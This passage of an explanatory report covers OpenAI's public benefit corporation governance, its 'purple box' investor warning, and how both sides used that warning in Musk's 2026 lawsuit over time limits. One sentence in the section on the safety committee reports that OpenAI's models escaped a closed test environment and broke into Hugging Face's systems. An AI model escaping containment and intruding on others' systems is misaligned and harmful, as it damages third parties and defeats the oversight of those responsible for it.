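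| | Mission-first clause | PBC since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | All | Safety and security only |
| Place of profit in those decisions | Second to the mission | Excluded |
| Other decisions | Mission still first | Directors balance three interests |
| Mission | "Safe" AGI is developed and benefits all | AGI benefits all |
| Charter | Its principles outrank profit | PBC uses its principles, but the certificate does not include them |
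| Nonprofit's power | Manages the business | Appoints and removes directors, and approves safety decisions and major changes |
| State oversight | Through the nonprofit's board | Through the nonprofit's narrower powers, plus the two agreements |

On questions of safety and security, the new rule is stricter than the old clause. The operating agreement let a manager give profit some weight as long as the mission came first, while a PBC director deciding such a question may not give it any. On other questions, the mission no longer has to come first. Not For Private Gain's November statement gives lobbying as an example of a decision where commercial interests and the mission might conflict and where directors may now balance the two. The same is presumably true of pricing and the sharing of AGI's benefits, unless OpenAI reads "safety and security" very broadly.

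The missing word "safe" matters less than it might seem, because the PBC's mission must match the one in the nonprofit's certificate, which already lacked the word, and the Charter still contains principles on long-term safety. But the omission fits a pattern of changes to the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the 2025 form removed every reference to safety.

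The nonprofit also has less control than OpenAI suggested in its letter, because other shareholders can remove directors too. They need a two-thirds vote and may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the two-thirds is measured against all shares, holders of nearly nine-tenths of the stock outside the nonprofit would have to vote together, based on October 2025 holdings. The overlap between the two boards is a more immediate weakness. At the time of the recapitalization, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's. The states required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not named one by September 2026.

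Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two model delays and had caused others by requesting more information. That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule as a result, though it did not know what part the committee had played. OpenAI had still not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security.

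### Whether OpenAI still warns investors this way

The attorneys general and Not For Private Gain describe parts of the PBC's certificate that deal with the mission, the directors' duties and voting rights. Those parts contain nothing like the donation warning. A certificate would be an odd place for such a warning, so an offering document is a better comparison.

CNBC obtained an OpenAI document for prospective investors in March 2026, when the company was completing a funding round of more than $110 billion. Its long risk section, written in the style of a stock-market prospectus, covered OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, a possible shortage of chips, lawsuits, and roughly $665 billion in expected spending on computing through 2030. It also listed the company's unusual structure, a public benefit corporation with a nonprofit parent, as a business risk. CNBC did not report any advice to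 think of the investment as a donation or any doubt about the value of money after AGI.

OpenAI could not have reused the old notice unchanged, because the law now requires its directors to weigh shareholders' interests on most decisions. The company can no longer say without qualification that its mission outranks profit, though it can still warn shareholders that it may never make a profit.

OpenAI filed its draft registration statement confidentially in 2026, Gizmodo reported, so the version ordinary investors will read is not yet public. According to FOX Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, a company that files this way can begin the process of going public without immediately disclosing detailed financial information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the expected listing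 in the first half of 2027, so the prospectus may not become public until then.

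## How both sides used the warning in Musk's lawsuit

A jury saw the purple box warning in the spring of 2026, mainly as evidence of what Elon Musk had known as a donor. Musk gave the OpenAI nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent, and left its board in February 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026.

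Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. He said OpenAI had breached the trust by becoming a profit-seeking business, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He also claimed unjust enrichment, a demand that someone return a benefit they kept unfairly at another's expense. He wanted up to $134 billion and the removal of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman.

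Musk never invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm, so the purple box was not part of any deal he made. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he conceded on the stand that no contract governed his gifts. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. He relied on his understanding of OpenAI's founding mission and on its corporate charter.

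OpenAI had tried to end the case before trial, partly by arguing that a donor could not sue. Musk had given his money through an intermediary charity and through donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a gift and pass it on at the donor's suggestion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), holding that someone who gives money for a specific charitable purpose may sue to enforce that purpose. OpenAI disputed that California law had extended this right to donors.

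Her ruling reduces the main weakness of the binding reading, which is that hardly anyone could enforce the duty. But it helps donors who attached a purpose to their gifts, and Musk still had to prove that he had done so. It gives no new rights to an investor who signed papers containing the purple box.

### Why the dates mattered

Musk's claims failed if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong too long before he sued. Devtake, a technology site, reported three cut-off dates. Counting back from the filing dates in an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) shows which claim each date very probably applies to.

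| Claim | Time limit | Counted back from | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | Complaint of August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | Complaint of August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 3 years | Amended complaint of November 14, 2024 | November 14, 2021 |

The time limit for suing can start to run before a plaintiff has proof or even actual knowledge. In its motion to end the case, OpenAI (2025) quoted a California appeal ruling that it is enough to learn "facts that should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation". Under that test, a document that Musk received but did not read could still count against him.

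### What Altman sent to Musk

Press accounts conflict on the dates of the two key documents and on who sent them. The judge's January order, which sets out the undisputed facts, settles the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 31, 2018 | Altman sends Musk the term sheet for OpenAI LP. Musk does not reply. |
| March 6, 2019 | Altman sends Musk a draft of the announcement of OpenAI LP. Musk does not reply. |
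| March 11, 2019 | OpenAI publishes the announcement. Musk asks Altman to "be explicit" that he has no financial interest in the for-profit arm. |
| July 2019 | OpenAI announces Microsoft's $1 billion investment. |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment, and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft". |
| October 2022 | Musk writes "This is a bait and switch" in a text exchange. |
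| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion. |

Altman emailed Musk on March 6, 2019 to say that OpenAI had created the capped-profit company and raised a first round of money "led by Reid and Vinod" (Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla). He added that OpenAI had made it clear to all investors "that they should never expect a profit". In the version read out at trial, that sentence ends "see purple box below".

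Sources differ on who sent Musk the email. The judge found that Altman did, and Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* agrees. Adi Robertson wrote in The Verge's running log of the trial that Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director who also worked for Musk, forwarded it to him. Both could be true if Musk received two copies. The difference matters little because Musk did not deny getting the message.

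Altman's email came with the draft announcement, so "below" most likely refers to the purple box in that draft, not the one in the term sheet six months earlier. The published announcement does not mention a donation, so Musk probably received the donation warning in August 2018 and a different box, about the mission and profit, in March 2019.

Altman's summary was also stronger than the notice. In the 2018 term sheet, OpenAI warned investors of the risk that it "may never make" a profit. Altman told Musk that investors should never expect one, which made the arrangement sound much closer to charity.

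### OpenAI's argument from the notice

OpenAI used the papers to show that Musk had known about the for-profit arm for more than five years before he sued. It argued in its motion that he knew the key terms by 2019. Altman testified that he had explained the plan to Musk in person before sending the term sheet, according to Lopatto and Field (2026) in The Verge's log. The two men went through documents at a friendly meeting, and Zilis texted afterwards that she was glad Musk had been able to think about "the investment thing so it won't irk him later". Altman said Musk raised no objection but declined to invest because he no longer put money into start-ups he did not control.

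William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk to point to any message from 2018 or 2019 in which he had objected. Musk answered that he was fine with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm, but Savitt said that was not the question.

Musk's message of March 11, 2019 is enough to prove OpenAI's point that he knew the for-profit arm existed, whatever he had read. But Musk's complaint was that the arm had taken over the charity, and he could learn much less about that from the papers. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap or told him about the transfer of all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit side.

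Musk called the cap "illusory". An OpenAI representative testified that investors had to receive "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in what was left. Readers of the March 2019 announcement could see from its 100-times limit that the cap was very high. Musk could not have worked out the total from that limit, because the total also depended on how much people invested. The $250 billion probably includes OpenAI's later deals with Microsoft.

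Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a related point when he took Altman through Microsoft terms that were missing from the 2018 term sheet. Lopatto, who was covering the trial, thought Molo was using his time poorly, since nobody had negotiated those terms in 2018. But that timing helps Musk, because he could not have learned from the term sheet about terms that did not yet exist.

The term sheet also creates a difficulty for OpenAI. Someone checking in 2018 whether OpenAI was drifting away from its charitable purpose would have found the donation warning at the top and the mission ranked above profit, and would have had less reason to investigate if they believed those words.

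### Musk's argument from the notice

Molo made that reply on Musk's behalf through his questioning. He showed Musk the email about the purple box, and Musk said of Altman, "I assumed he meant what he said." Before the trial, Musk's lawyers had cited the same email as an example of OpenAI not being open about its shift to profit. By Musk's account, he lost trust "by degrees". When he told Altman in 2020 that OpenAI looked "hypocritical" after its deal with Microsoft, Altman assured him that it was keeping to its mission. He became convinced otherwise only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

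How far the box could have reassured Musk depends on how much of it he read. He testified that he had read the term sheet's bolded headline, which Courthouse News identifies as the donation warning, but not the "fine print". In an exchange reported by The Verge, Savitt brought out that Musk had said several times in an earlier deposition that he did not think he had read the document or looked at it closely. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, since a person who glances at a headline may later say that he did not read the document. But the version he gave at trial was convenient, because it let him rely on the most reassuring line while knowing nothing about the rest of the four-page document.

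The headline was also of little use to Musk, because the donation warning contains no promise about who will control the company or what it will prioritize. The statement that the mission takes precedence over profit was further down, in the part Musk said he had not read. Altman's email is therefore better evidence for Musk than the term sheet, because it was short and Musk did not claim to have skipped it.

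It is harder to say whether he was right to believe the email. Altman had just told him that two well-known technology investors led the first round, and Musk, who runs several companies, knew that such people normally want a return. But Altman wrote the sentence himself, without qualification, to a co-founder and major donor, so OpenAI was in a weak position to argue that Musk should not have taken it literally.

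Brockman's private notes from November 2017 gave Musk some support, because they suggest that OpenAI's leaders had not been frank with him even before the term sheet. Brockman wrote that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit company, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) answers that Brockman was worrying about a commitment that Musk had demanded but the others never gave. OpenAI also published notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk talked about moving from a nonprofit to a for-profit corporation that would be "essentially philanthropic". These notes make it hard to believe that a for-profit arm in itself would have alarmed him. That fits his testimony that he did not mind one, but it also means that he did not need the purple box to reassure him about it.

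The larger problem for Musk is that he wrote publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had in effect captured OpenAI, eleven months before the earliest of the three cut-off dates. A reassuring notice from 2018 or 2019 does not explain why he failed to investigate after that, so he had to rely on Altman's later assurances. His "bait and switch" text was better for him because he sent it after all three cut-offs, but it shows only that he was angry in October 2022, not that he had no earlier suspicions.

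### The money manager's reading

Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, did study the term sheet. He wrote to Zilis that it was a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He found it "kinda hard to push a narrative" in which investors were not focused on their returns, and doubted the terms fitted the story of a noble cause pursued without regard to money. He also asked whether Altman would offer Musk a board seat.

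The email was good evidence for OpenAI on timing. It showed that a financially experienced reader could read the term sheet, including the purple box, and conclude that this was a business meant to make money for its backers. It did not prove that Musk had reached the same conclusion, and Birchall testified that he had never discussed the term sheet with Musk. The law sometimes treats a person as knowing what their agent learns while handling their affairs. Birchall's question about a board seat suggests that he was considering the offer on Musk's behalf, but this is an inference from one line of an email.

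The same evidence was awkward for OpenAI in another way. Birchall, whose job was to assess investments, told one of its lawyers under questioning that he had thought "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic". This comes close to the view that the purple box was a risk disclosure on an ordinary investment.

Birchall was right about the economics, since investors did want a return. But "plain vanilla" is a poor description of a term sheet under which the board owed duties only to the nonprofit. His email did not address whether profit or the mission would take priority if the two conflicted.

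The court could assess both sides' arguments about timing without deciding whether the notice was binding. OpenAI needed only to show that Musk had learned, or should have learned, enough from the papers to look further. Musk's argument required only that he had reasonably believed what Altman told him, which was possible even if nobody could enforce Altman's statements.

### The verdict and the appeal

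In January 2026 the judge thought the evidence on timing was too evenly contested to decide without a trial. On May 18, after 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow its finding, but she adopted it immediately. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

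The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to the verdict form described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, whether the purple box had bound the company, or whether OpenAI had broken the promise in the box.

The verdict also doesn't show how much the purple box influenced the jury. The jurors gave no reasons, and they had other grounds for the same answer, including Musk's public remarks in 2020. Glitchwire reported testimony from an accountant hired by OpenAI that the nonprofit had spent all of Musk's donations by August 2021. If so, any misuse of his own money probably happened before the cut-off for the trust claim. A juror could have accepted this without considering the purple box.

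Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a post quoted by DW, he accused the judge of giving a "free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep it quiet for a few years. This misdescribes the rule, because the time limit for suing does not start to run while a wrong is hidden from someone who could not reasonably have discovered it. The jury found that Musk knew, or could have found out, in time to sue.

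An appeal would face two obstacles. A party can normally appeal only after the trial court has finished the whole case, and other claims by Musk and counterclaims by OpenAI were still undecided. Molo said he would ask for permission to appeal before they were resolved. Also, appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and the date by which Musk should have known is largely a matter of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get another hearing on his rights as a donor, which a court could decide without ruling on what OpenAI owed the investors who signed the document containing the warning.
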